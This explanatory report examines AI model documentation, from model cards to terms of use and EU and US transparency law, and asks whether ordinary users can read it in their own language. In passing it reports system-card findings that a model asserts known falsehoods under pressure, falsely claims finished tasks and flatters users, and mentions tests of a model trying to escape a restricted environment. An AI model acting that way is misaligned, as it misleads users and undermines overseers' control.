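# Can AI Model Documentation Inform Users in Their Own Language?

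## What is model documentation, and who is it written for?

Model documentation is any text that a developer or deployer publishes to describe an AI system's purpose, performance, limitations and rules of use. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. They can be the same company, as when the maker of a chatbot offers it to the public, or separate organisations, as when a city buys software to score benefit claims. The system is built around a model, which is a program that has learned from examples to classify, predict or write. Documentation ranges from one line under a chat window to 300-page reports, and most of it was written for engineers.

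### Six kinds of document

| Document | Publisher | What it is | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | Structured summary of one model's intended uses, test results and limitations | Engineers who choose or adapt a model |
| System card | Developer | Longer report on a deployed AI product, covering the model, its safeguards and its safety tests | Safety researchers, regulators, other AI companies |
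| Instructions for deployers | Developer | Manual for the organisation that puts the system to use | The deployer's technical, legal and managerial staff |
| Terms of use | Developer or deployer | Contract on what users may do and who bears which risk | Users at sign-up, lawyers in a dispute |
| In-product notice | Developer or deployer | Short message inside the product, such as a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes | Users, while they work |
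| Notice of a decision | Deployer | Letter or message about an outcome and how to challenge it | The person whom the decision concerns |

Anyone with a browser can open a model card or a system card, but publishers write them with specialists in mind. The introduction to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) expresses the hope that its extra detail "will empower developers". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces system cards to Meta, the owner of Facebook, which argued that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a description of the model alone misses much of it. This wider scope makes system cards longer and more demanding to read. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its chatbot Claude runs to page 210. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, even a reviewer who habitually reads each new system card admits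 to skipping parts of a 319-page one.

The European Union's AI Act requires instructions for deployers of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires these instructions to include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may lower that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. The information must be "comprehensible to deployers". The article does not cover a claimant whose file the system processes.

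Terms of use, in-product notices and notices of decisions go to ordinary people. But an in-product notice has room for only a sentence or two, so what the developer knows about where the system fails tends to stay in the longer documents.

### What the model cards proposal asked for

A team mostly at Google introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They complained that developers released models with very little information about how well they worked, and that systematic errors were discovered only after harming people. They gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

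Their remedy was a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Above all, they asked developers to break down test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender together, because an average can hide poor results for one group. They drew up a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The section on intended use also covered uses to avoid, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys.

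"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven audiences that a model card, a single short document, is meant to serve: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, individuals with some knowledge of machine learning, and "impacted individuals". People in the last group might use a card to understand how a model works or to "pursue remedies".

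That is a lot to ask of two pages, and the paper's sample cards suggest whose needs come first when audiences compete. The smile detector's card reports a "false omission rate", and the second sample, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, reports "pinned AUC". An engineer can use these measures, but they are no use to somebody who has just lost a job or a payment. None of the nine sections covers what language the card is written in or where an affected person should take a complaint. The closest item is an address for questions and comments about the model. Mitchell and colleagues recognized that their hope needed testing, and left it to future work to study how different readers interpret and use the cards.

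In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed model cards to ten experts, then tested an interactive version with analysts who use AI models at work but have no formal training in them. One expert, a policy researcher, called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but doubted that it met the needs of the engineer's client. Others objected to the jargon or wanted help understanding why a given figure mattered. The general public would presumably struggle more than the analysts, who were non-experts only by the standards of the field.

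Plainer wording alone does not make a model card useful to users. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace judged that existing cards "may be largely inscrutable for laypeople" and rewrote part of one for lawmakers. Where Meta had described its Llama 3.1 model as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture", they explained that it uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text. A lawmaker can follow the new version, but it does not help a user who wants to know when to doubt the model's answers, because both versions describe how the model works. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) also raises the possibility that developers see the cards merely as marketing.

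### Four readers of one system

For most purposes, the seven audiences reduce to four: the developer, the deployer, the user and the affected person. An affected person is someone an AI system helps make a decision about, whether or not they use the system. In government benefits, one of the fields that Mitchell and colleagues thought model cards would suit, these can be four very different parties.

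Suppose a city benefits office buys a tool that flags claims likely to contain an error or a fraud. A flag holds up payment until a caseworker has checked the file. Of every 1,000 claims, 50 really are faulty. The tool flags 40 of those 50, and it also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for real tools.)

The developer's engineers want error rates. The tool misses 10 of 50 faulty claims (a false negative rate of 20%) and wrongly flags 95 of 950 sound ones (a false positive rate of 10%). They also need to know which version produced these results, on what data, and whether the rates differ between groups of claimants.

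The office is the deployer, and its managers have to decide whether the tool suits their city. They need to know whether the developer tested it on people like the city's claimants, whether accuracy falls when an applicant submits foreign documents, and whether the staff can check 135 flagged files in every thousand without long delays. Public agencies often cannot find this out. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), they lack visibility into model risks and changes between versions, and the existing information is scattered across white papers, model cards, system cards and blog posts.

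The user is the caseworker, who needs to know that 95 of the 135 flags, about 70%, fall on sound claims, and to have some idea of which kinds of claim tend to be wrongly flagged. The engineer's 10% figure comes from the same test results, but it is almost useless to the caseworker and may well mislead, because it is easily read as "one flag in ten is wrong". The two figures differ so much because sound claims vastly outnumber faulty ones.

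The claimant never sees the tool but needs to know that software contributed to the delay, that a flag is not a finding of fraud, what information the tool used, and how to correct that information. Most importantly, the claimant needs to know how to appeal a decision and the deadline for starting the appeal.

Readers have different interests as well as different questions. Mitchell and colleagues observed that people who run a surveillance system may care most about the targets it misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. The same difference can arise between the benefits office and its claimants. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that a card list all the error rates and explain which ones the developer prioritized and why.

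With a consumer chatbot, the developer is usually also the deployer, and the user is usually the one who bears the consequences of a wrong answer. But when an employer pastes a job application into the chatbot and asks for a verdict, the employer is the user, and a wrong answer can harm the applicant.

### From publication to action

For any of these people to benefit directly from a document, five things have to happen:

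1. The text exists in a language the person reads.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person reads it.
4. The person understands it.
5. The person does something differently as a result.

A document loses people at each step between publication and use, and the losses multiply. In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 claimants can get a notice in a language they read well. If half of them see it, half of those read it, half of those understand it and half of those act on it, the notice helps 50 people. Translating it for the other 200 raises the total only to about 62 if nothing else changes. Translation may still determine whether the notice helps a claimant who reads no English, but the number of language versions is a poor measure of how many people a document has informed.

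A sequence like this assumes that the text is good, which is optimistic. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, a US Navy report on whether simpler words and sentences make a text easier to understand, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) held that a usable text must be accurate, complete, easy to find and easy to comprehend. They explained that many manuals fall short because documentation comes free with a product that the customer wants for other reasons, so a better manual raises the producer's costs but hardly increases sales. AI developers supply documentation on much the same terms.

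People can also benefit from model documentation without reading it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a review in which specialists at a research institute compared that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. A journalist or an advice worker may pass on such findings in their audience's language. Most laypeople may well learn about a system card's contents this way, though they still have to notice and understand what they read or are told.

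The fifth step needs a standard, because a reader can also change behaviour for the worse. That standard is calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

Calibrated reliance is easy to confuse with a suitable general level of trust, but the two differ. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who believes every answer responds properly 80 times and overrelies 20 times. If the user then reads a notice that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and so accepts 80% of its answers at random, they will on average accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones. That makes 68 proper responses, fewer than before, even though the user's trust now matches the chatbot's accuracy.

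It would help users to be able to tell a system's wrong answers from its right ones. Often that means knowing the recognisable kinds of situation in which the system tends to go wrong, or knowing when an answer is worth checking elsewhere. Crisan and colleagues similarly argued for "productive skepticism", which would let people adjust their trust to a particular context and use.

### What a readability score measures

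Of the five steps, understanding is the one with a famous shortcut. A readability score is a number computed from sentence and word length that estimates how much schooling a text demands. The best-known version, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, expresses the result in years of American school:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Under the formula, a 30-word sentence averaging 1.8 syllables per word scores 11.7 + 21.24 − 15.59 = 17.35, about grade 17, which is beyond a four-year university degree. A 12-word sentence averaging 1.4 syllables per word scores 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 5.61, about grade 6, the level of a child of eleven or twelve.

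The constants come from a US Navy study, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), which tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half of those reading at ninth-grade level could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. The researchers then looked for the combination of sentence length and syllable count that best predicted those grades. They considered such formulas accurate only to within about one grade, and they meant theirs for Navy readers of Navy manuals.

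The score began as a prediction of understanding, but it measures form. Reversing the words of a sentence doesn't change the grade, and explaining a hard term can make it worse. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) discusses a summary that introduces acute respiratory distress syndrome and explains it as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the text 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or higher. Across 60 summaries of scientific papers, the correlation between Flesch-Kincaid grades and readers' ratings was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings are opinions, though, and a reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it.

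Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test with simpler words and shorter sentences, which cut the average readability score from grade 11.3 to 5.5. They gave the versions to Navy recruits in five experiments, and comprehension hardly changed. The only improvement of practical size was among weak readers who had to answer questions without the text in front of them. Simplifying only the vocabulary helped these readers, though it had lowered the readability score least. A company that shortens its sentences until a notice reaches grade 6 may therefore not have made it any easier to understand. To find out, it would need a comprehension test, in which readers look for a fact in the text and answer questions about it.

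Plain writing is still useful, especially for people who read English as a second language. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of them second-language readers, as they read news articles in original and simplified versions. Simplification cut reading time by 12 milliseconds a word for native speakers and 32 for second-language readers. Yet Flesch-Kincaid and the other standard formulas predicted poorly where the reading would become easier, even though researchers had fitted them to English. A Flesch-Kincaid grade for a text in Turkish or Vietnamese lacks even that basis.

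## What do the documents tell an ordinary reader, and in which languages?

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models for download, is the largest public source of model cards. A model's card is the text on its page. The site encourages developers to write cards but hosts models without them, so it gives a fair picture of what developers document when they are mostly free to choose.

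### What model cards leave out

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the site as it stood on 1 October 2022, when it held 74,970 models. Only 32,111 models, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program that searched the cards for the usual sections found one on training in 74.3% of them, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. A reader could learn from a typical card how the developer had built the model, but not how well it worked or where it went wrong.

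When the team sorted the sentences in the limitations sections by theme, they found that only 27.2% of these sections, or less than 5% of all cards, described faults of the model itself. Some of those faults were purely technical, such as a maximum input length. Other sections gave disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production". The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to get scores broken down by group.

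Popular models had better cards, but most still lacked a section on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Their cards averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

Effort probably explains part of the pattern. Hugging Face's user research had found that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. By contrast, model-building software had automatically generated about 85% of the 639 environmental impact sections. A limitations section takes more work because the developer has to look for failures and then admit to them in public.

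Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a card of about 600 words for each, spending about 40 minutes per card. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

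The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within about three weeks of both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. It is still unclear from the trial whether cards attract downloads at all.

Download counts are a weak measure of how well model cards inform people. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that the counts include automatic requests from software. An engineer who downloads a model after seeing its card also may not understand the model's limitations.

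In 2025, *Model Cards Revisited* compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines on ethical AI. Five of the cards came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models then trending on Hugging Face, so the sample was, if anything, better than average. All ten described the model's data, training or test results. Six included some assessment of the risks of using the model, four of them from the praised group. But developers largely overlooked fairness, explainability (why a model gives the answers it gives) and user autonomy. They also rarely described what makes a model more or less accurate, which is probably the most serious gap for users.

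A newer figure is much higher than the 17.4% from 2022, but the two aren't comparable. Wu and colleagues studied what distinguishes popular models from unpopular ones, using 66,909 models collected on 28 February 2026. As a side check, they searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found explicit content on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. A card passed if it covered any one of the four subjects, and all 18 came from the most popular tenth of the models. Because the sample is so small, the true share among popular cards could be anywhere from roughly 44% to 84%. The closest earlier figure is the 39% for limitations sections among the top 100, so there may well have been some improvement.

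Seventeen of the same 18 cards contained a block of example code. Even the developers of popular models seem to show engineers how to run a model more reliably than they tell anyone when not to run it.

### What users of the large assistants are offered

People who use ChatGPT or Gemini have little reason to visit Hugging Face. When they sign up, they see terms of use and a privacy policy.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the terms of six assistants from the point of view of a consumer in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The terms, as they stood on 6 November 2025, filled 21 documents. None of the documents described the specific functions of the service or gave any assurance of accuracy. All six companies reserved the right to change the service without notice and made users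 solely responsible for what the assistant produces. They listed forbidden uses at length and warned that users who break the rules can lose their accounts, but they did not state what the service is suitable for or which tasks it does badly.

The researchers' own difficulties suggest how hard the terms are to follow. Two people independently answered 59 questions about each service. In 86 cases across the six services, one of them missed or misread something, or the two gave conflicting answers. Copilot accounted for 24 of these cases and Le Chat for only 2, though the comparison is rough because different pairs of readers handled different services. Mistral, which makes Le Chat, was the only company that kept its terms in a single document. Microsoft and Google mixed the terms for their assistants with those for other products, and the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page. The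 readers in the study knew what they were looking for and had time to find it, which may not be true of someone signing up for a chatbot.

Privacy policies are long as well. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of the policies that nine AI companies had published up to August 2025. The average version had 3,346 words, about 15 minutes' reading. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade in 2025 was 15.74, a reading level close to the end of a four-year university degree.

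This table combines their counts with the disagreements that Pandit and colleagues recorded:

| Company | Average words in privacy policy, to August 2025 | Additional privacy documents, August 2025 | Disagreements between two readers of the terms, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 5 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 27 | 14 |
| Google | Not counted (policy covers the whole company) | 3 | 15 |
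| Microsoft | Not studied | Not studied | 24 |
| Mistral | 2,462 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 1 | 23 |
| Alibaba | 3,447 | 0 | Not studied |

The privacy policies of ordinary websites and apps were shorter and simpler in 2019, with an average of 2,178 words and a median reading grade of 13.2. Tao and colleagues chose this older baseline because more recent policies may also cover AI features. However, some of the difference may be due to privacy policies in general getting longer over six years, rather than to AI.

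They also measured vagueness, and found that in 2025 about 75% of sentences contained at least one word from a list of "obfuscating" terms such as "might" or "sometimes". The figure for general software in 2021 was 72%, so AI companies are not unusual. A word like "might" can also be accurate rather than evasive, because a chatbot's output varies. The researchers note that a company can make a policy less vague by adding technical detail, but that this makes it harder to read.

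Some of the most useful information about how an assistant behaves is in these privacy documents, where few people would look for it. OpenAI explains in its policy that ChatGPT works by "predicting the words most likely to appear next". Elon Musk's company xAI warns that correcting false personal information in a model's output may not be feasible. Google advises Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This is good documentation because a user can follow it without knowing anything about AI, but it appears in a supplementary notice, one of 52 extra documents that Tao and colleagues found across the companies they studied. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced AI tools that answer questions about their documents, which may help people who already know what to ask.

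System cards vary widely in length. In a blog review called *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's cards "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". That is a specialist's complaint, and most users would benefit from a shorter document, as long as it keeps the parts that matter to them.

### A plain-language summary compared with its source

Anthropic (2026) publishes a summary of each model's purpose, training, safety tests and safeguards on its Transparency Hub, a public website. It describes these summaries as "accessible highlights" of longer technical assessments. As of 2 October 2026, the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about 1,500 words long.

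At its best the hub is much easier to read than a system card. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the result of a factual recall test in a 38-word sentence about "closed-book factual questions" on which the model "abstains less often" than its predecessor, with a net score "within error bars". That sentence scores about grade 18 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The hub's entry for Sonnet 5.5 describes the same kind of test as asking Claude questions on 41 subjects, without letting it look things up online, and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. It then says that Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than the previous Sonnet but also gave slightly more wrong answers. The hub's two sentences score about grade 10. The entry also explains that an AI model "hallucinates" when it states false information as if it were true.

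Still, users can do little with this result, because the text ranks Sonnet 5.5 against other Claude models without giving the share of answers that were wrong or naming the subjects where errors were most common. A person deciding whether to check an answer about medicine or tax would need those details more than the ranking.

Other entries are much less readable. The one for Fable 5.1 has a passage that begins "Across both scenarios", with no scenarios mentioned before it. The entry for Claude Opus 5 repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about the model's capability from the system card's executive summary. Several entries describe a model as having "CB-1 capabilities", a category from Anthropic's risk policy, before explaining what that means.

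A clear summary can also mislead by what it omits, as the Fable 5.1 entry does on honesty. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) On the hub, Anthropic reports that an automated audit found the model "somewhat more honest" than earlier ones and less likely to hallucinate, invent the contents of files or earlier messages, claim falsely that it has finished a task, or flatter the user.

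The system card's executive summary supports the points about invented contents and unfinished tasks, and adds two results missing from the text of the hub entry. First, the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often follows standing instructions to assert something it can identify as false, provided it assesses the harm as low. Second, it declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

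The second omission is probably worse for an ordinary reader. "Hallucinates less" sounds as if the model makes up fewer facts. The hub explains the word only in terms of files and messages given to the model, but the number of wrong answers went up on questions answered from memory. A careful reader of the hub could therefore trust the model more on the kind of question where the system card gives a reason to check.

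Anthropic refers readers to the system card for the full results, and it does not seem to avoid bad news as a rule. In the entry for the newer Sonnet 5.5, it reports both the increase in wrong answers and a weaker result than the previous Sonnet's on honesty under pressure. But the choice of tests changes from one entry to the next. The entry for Haiku 5.5 covers elections and attacks by hackers, while the one for Opus 5.5 covers conversations about eating disorders and the model's attempts to escape a restricted test environment. A user therefore cannot tell from the hub's text which of these models is more honest.

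The hub's entry for Fable 5.1 also omits information relevant to readers who use Claude in other languages. It contains neither the sentence "Output quality varies by language," which is on page 11 of the system card, nor the multilingual test results, which appear around page 200.

### Language versions

According to its system card, Claude typically replies in the language the user writes in. The card is in English, so someone who uses Claude entirely in Turkish or Vietnamese has to read English to learn how well it works in that language.

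It is hard to tell from published research how far other documents close this gap. The table below covers six large developers and draws on the companies' own cards, the privacy documents that Tao and colleagues collected, and the terms that Pandit and colleagues quote. "English" means that an English version existed at the time given, though versions in other languages may have existed too. A question mark means that the point is not established, so the company may still offer a translation.

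| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card, 2025–2026 | English | English | English | ? | ? | ? |
| Terms of use, 6 November 2025 | English | English | English | English | English | ? |
| Privacy documents, August 2025 | English | English | English | English | English | English |
| Help articles on privacy, August 2025 | English | English | None found | None found | None found | None found |
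| In-product notice, as of December 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Version that prevails in a dispute, as of December 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The evidence on terms and privacy documents is more than a year old, and companies may have added languages since. The documents studied are also all in English partly because of how researchers chose them. Tao and colleagues began with 19 AI companies and kept 11, excluding those without wide international use and those whose privacy documents were not in English. That was sensible for a study comparing wording and grade levels, but readers cannot learn from it what a Chinese company tells its Chinese users, or whether a French translation is as complete as the original. Pandit and colleagues also quote only in English, though they took the position of a consumer in the European Union, which has 24 official languages.

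Companies adapt their documents to local laws. Tao and colleagues found three ways they do this: a separate policy for a region, such as OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe; a section within a general policy, such as Anthropic's for residents of Brazil; and a supplementary document, such as Meta's terms for AI services in the United Kingdom. But even a good explanation of Brazilians' legal rights is useless to most of them if it is available only in English.

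Translations would need continual updating. Tao and colleagues counted 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and 12 of Mistral's between September 2023 and May 2025. After each revision, a translation can be out of date for a time, and someone who reads only the translation has no easy way to notice.

Contracts written in several languages often have a clause specifying which version prevails if the versions differ. Suppose the English terms let a company close an account without warning, while the Spanish translation promises a warning first. If the English version prevails, a customer who read the Spanish may have relied on a promise the company never made. Such a translation can still help people understand the terms, but they need to be told, in their own language, that it is not the binding text.

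The evidence is better on which law governs a contract than on which language version prevails. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six services accepted that the consumer's local law applies. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived. DeepSeek also required disputes to be resolved in China, and Mistral required them to be resolved in France. Even with an excellent Portuguese translation, DeepSeek's terms would still require a user in Lisbon to pursue a complaint in China under Chinese law.

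## Does the law require documentation that users can read in their own language?

The law mostly does not require this. Laws that specify a language tend to cover contracts and personal data, while AI laws usually don't specify one, or protect the organisation that buys a system rather than the people who use it.

| Rule | Audience and content | Language | Clarity | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems: purpose, accuracy, known risks | One that deployers easily understand, chosen by each member state (preamble only) | Concise, complete, correct and clear | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
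| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The public: that they are dealing with AI or with certain AI-made content | None stated | Clear and distinguishable | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Users of very large platforms and search engines: terms of use | Official languages of every member state served | Clear and plain, with a summary | 2023 for the first platforms |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 12 | People whose data a company uses: what it does with the data | None stated | Intelligible, in clear and plain language | 25 May 2018 |
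| California's SB 53 | The public: a new frontier model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages | None stated | Clear and conspicuous publication | 1 January 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Consumers: that a business will use software for an important decision about them | Languages the business normally uses with Californian consumers | Plain, without jargon | 1 January 2027 |
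| Colorado's AI act of 2024 | Consumers: that AI will help make an important decision about them | Languages the business normally uses with consumers | Plain language | Postponed to 30 June 2026, then apparently replaced |
| India's data protection act of 2023 | People whose consent a company seeks: which data it wants and why | English or any of 22 Indian languages, as the person chooses | Clear and plain language | May 2027 |

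### Manuals for the organisations that buy AI

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to write good documentation. The text published by the European Commission requires developers to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how it performs for the particular groups it is meant for. The last requirement resembles the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards.

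The article does not mention language. Under Recital 72, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the instructions should be in a language the intended deployers can easily understand, and each member state determines which. They should also include examples of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid, where appropriate. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself. Regulators have a firmer guarantee, because Article 21 is binding and requires developers to give them documents on request in an official EU language they easily understand.

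If the benefits office from the earlier example were in Lisbon, its managers could expect instructions in Portuguese, but Article 13 gives claimants no right to see those instructions in any language. Under Article 26, the office would have to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. That article doesn't specify a language either.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delays were needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were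 not ready.

The delay can be even longer for older systems. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the Lisbon office buys its tool now and the design doesn't change significantly, its staff may have to wait until then for instructions that meet the Act's standard.

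### Notices to the public

Article 50 already applies, and it protects ordinary people directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* sets out its duties. Companies that make chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

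The Commission hopes that such notices will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", but a company can comply fully with Article 50 without telling the public anything about accuracy. Someone who learns that the adviser on a bank's website is a machine may become more careful in general, yet still has no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), information counts as clear only if people can notice it, access it and easily understand it. A notice that appears only in the terms of use or in documentation is not enough, so a model card cannot satisfy Article 50 by itself. The Commission also rejects statements such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which name a technology without explaining what it means for the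 user.

The clearest rule on language is in a footnote about children. If the target audience includes children, notices must be in the official language or languages of the country where the company offers the service. The guidance for adults is less direct. A company may omit the notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but it must judge this from its likely audience's point of view and consider "social, cultural, and linguistic factors". An English speaker might recognize a chatbot as AI because its English name includes "AI", while a customer who reads only Greek might not.

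The European Commission also expects companies to adapt notices for children, elderly people and people with disabilities whenever these groups are likely to be among the users, as with any service open to the general public. It recommends simpler wording for people with limited digital skills. It considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as when users have lower literacy. But literacy is a different problem from language, because a Polish engineer working in Denmark may read well and still be unable to read even a simply worded notice in Danish.

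An English-only notice in an app marketed to pensioners in Portugal would be hard to defend as easy to understand. But this is an inference from a general standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Notices in official languages would also not reach everyone. A service in Germany could satisfy the rule for children with a German notice that a child newly arrived from Syria cannot read.

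The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until all language versions were available. The guidelines would apply only from then. The duties began on 2 August, so companies had to follow the law before the official guidance on it took effect.

The European Commission has probably since formally adopted the guidelines. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and, as last updated on 5 November, offered them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. But the page gives no date for formal adoption, and if there was no Romanian version, the Commission had not met its own condition for formal adoption.

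The 2026 amending law did not change the start date for chatbot notices, but it gave developers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. These marks help software detect AI-made content and do not inform a human reader.

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small companies. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

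### Terms of use and privacy statements

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a much clearer rule about language. It applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate. They must also provide a concise summary of the terms that includes the ways to seek redress.

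A chatbot falls under this rule only if it receives such a designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and late that year the Commission was assessing whether to designate it. Designation would bring the terms to far more readers without making them more useful as documentation, since the terms that Pandit and colleagues examined did not state which tasks an assistant does badly.

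Contract law can have a similar effect on companies of any size. In 2016, a Berlin appeal court ruled against WhatsApp, which addressed German consumers in German but offered its terms only in English. The court accepted that everyday English is common in Germany but thought legal English was not. It barred WhatsApp from relying on the untranslated terms.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to explain what they do with personal data in an "intelligible" form and in "clear and plain language", but it does not specify which language. In 2018, European regulators issued joint guidance that a company targeting speakers of a language should provide a translation into it. Running a website in that language is one sign of targeting.

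In the best-known case, the Dutch data protection authority announced a €750,000 fine against TikTok in July 2021 because it had given its Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. The authority reasoned that these users could not readily understand the statement, so TikTok had not adequately explained how it collected and used their data. The breach had ended before the fine, and TikTok objected to the decision. The authority passed its other findings to the Irish regulator because TikTok had meanwhile set up its European base in Ireland.

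The decision matters for AI because a regulator derived a duty to translate from a general requirement to be clear, and Article 50 of the AI Act contains a similar requirement. But the Dutch case was easier because the users included children, and a company could argue that adults in the Netherlands usually read English well. The GDPR also covers only part of what users need to know. It requires a chatbot company to explain what happens to users' conversations and, for some automated decisions, the logic involved, but not how often the chatbot's answers about medicine are wrong.

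It is also unclear which languages a chatbot company targets. A shop that translates its website into Dutch has plainly chosen Dutch customers, but a general-purpose model may answer in Dutch, Turkish and Vietnamese only because its training data contained them. If the company translates the app's menus into a language or advertises in it, the case for a duty to provide documentation in that language is much stronger.

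### Rules in California, Colorado and India

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a report before or when they release a new one. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. It can be part of a model card or system card.

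The law does not require the report to be written in any of the languages the report lists. A developer can therefore comply by stating in English that its model supports Vietnamese. The law also does not define "supports" or require test results for each language. A Vietnamese speaker who can read the report will learn that the model can respond in Vietnamese, but not whether it makes more mistakes in Vietnamese than in English.

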